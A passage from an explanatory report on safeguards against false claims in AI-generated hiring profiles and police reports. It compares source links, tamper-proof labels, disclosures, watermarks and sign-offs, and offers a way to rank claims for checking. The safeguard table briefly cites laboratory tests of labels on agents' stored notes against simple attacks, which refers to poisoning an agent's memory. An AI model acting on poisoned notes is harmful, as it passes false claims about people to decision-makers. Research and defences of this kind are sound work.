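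A retraction can also remove too much. Motwani's software attached sources to everything an agent noted from outside documents in the same session, so true claims could disappear along with a false one. A separate record for each claim would reduce this problem. Corrections can't reach a printout or a forwarded email that nobody logged, and they may not undo the impression the claim made on a manager. Contacting two recipients is easy, but it is harder to contact the dozens of employers who may have bought the same report from a background-check company.

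### Which safeguards are in use

The evidence on these safeguards comes mostly from police software, fictional scenarios and a simulated office, not from applicants' files. The fact that a safeguard is in use also doesn't show that it reduces errors.

| Safeguard | Stage | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | In use | Laboratory tests show that many links don't support the claim |
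| Labels that models can't rewrite | Laboratory | Strong results with fictional claims |
| Labels on stored notes | Laboratory | Strong results with simple attacks and a simulated user |
| Keeping the first draft | In use; California law requires it for police | Policies, but no measured effect on errors |
| Planted errors | In use in some police departments | No figures from Axon on real errors |
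| Blocking rejections | Proposed for hiring | Laboratory results for AI agents only |
| Notice before a decision | In use for bought reports in the United States; proposed for chatbot queries | Cases in which people recognised errors afterwards |
| Sending corrections | A legal duty in Europe | Laboratory results for AI agents only |
| The complete claim record | Proposed | None for the record as a whole |

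### Why disclaimers, watermarks and sign-off boxes do less

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't show which of the five sentences about Whitlock to check. The disclosure SB 524 requires has the same weakness, because one statement covers a whole report.

Such a disclosure does help people find the affected files later. EFF asked police agencies for lists of reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which requires a disclosure, found more than 3,000 by searching for the program's name. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list. If a supplier discovers a fault in its model, an agency whose reports carry disclosures can find the ones to re-examine. But officers can delete the header or footer that Draft One adds, leaving only a log entry to show that they used the program.

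A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in a text that a detector can recognise. Google's SynthID creates one by slightly changing how a model chooses between suitable words. Google acknowledges that it works less well on factual answers, which leave little choice of words, and on text that has been thoroughly rewritten or translated. The phrase "Left after payroll investigation" is too short to carry a reliable pattern. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the text, so it would not distinguish a false claim from the four accurate sentences, which a model also wrote.

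A signature makes somebody responsible for a text, but it doesn't show what that person checked. In Draft One's standard statement, officers declare that they have reviewed the report "in detail", but they don't have to list which passages of the recording they played. They can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before they have to sign. EFF also reports that a bug let officers bypass the program's safeguards on at least three occasions. In Canada, the letter refusing Adé's application stated that an officer had verified the generated text, yet the letter described somebody else's duties.

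Departments can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of a draft's words before submitting it. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement and leave a false sentence untouched. A useful sign-off would name one claim and one source, for example "I compared this sentence with the second paragraph of the letter", so that another person could repeat the check in a minute or two.

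### Checking the most harmful claims first

Employers may object, sometimes correctly, that checking every claim would use up the time that AI saves. For example, if generated profiles save ten minutes for each of 200 applicants, they save about 33 hours in total. Checking all 1,000 sentences in those profiles at two minutes each would take just as long.

But some false sentences do far more harm than others, so an office can start with those. The value of a check is roughly:

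harm prevented per minute = chance the claim is false × harm if it is false × chance the check finds the error / minutes needed

All the numbers in the table are invented. In it, 5 per cent of each kind of claim is false, every check of a false claim finds the error, and harm is rated from 1 to 100.

| Kind of claim | Sentences | False | Harm of each false one | Total harm | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
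| Misconduct, crime, dismissal or illness | 60 | 3 | 100 | 300 | 2 |
| Employers, dates and qualifications | 340 | 17 | 10 | 170 | 11 |
| General descriptions | 600 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 |

Checking only the first group takes 2 hours and prevents 60 per cent of the harm. Checking both groups takes about 13 hours and prevents 94 per cent, and still leaves 20 of the 33 hours saved. The claim about Whitlock is in the first group, so the recruiter would compare it with the letter under either plan.

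The ranking depends on somebody sorting the claims correctly. "Better suited to a role without budget responsibility" sounds like a general description, but it could get a payroll manager's application rejected. The weights should also change with the job, since a false qualification matters more for a surgeon than for a receptionist. Checking a small random sample of the lowest group would show whether it contains harmful claims. Omissions need a separate check that starts from the letter and looks for its facts in the profile, because a fact missing from the profile never appears on the list.

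Draft One's default settings also restrict its use where an error would do more harm. Unless a department changes them, officers can't use the program for felonies, the most serious class of crime, or for any incident that led to an arrest. An officer could get round the block by entering a less serious charge, but the log would show the change.
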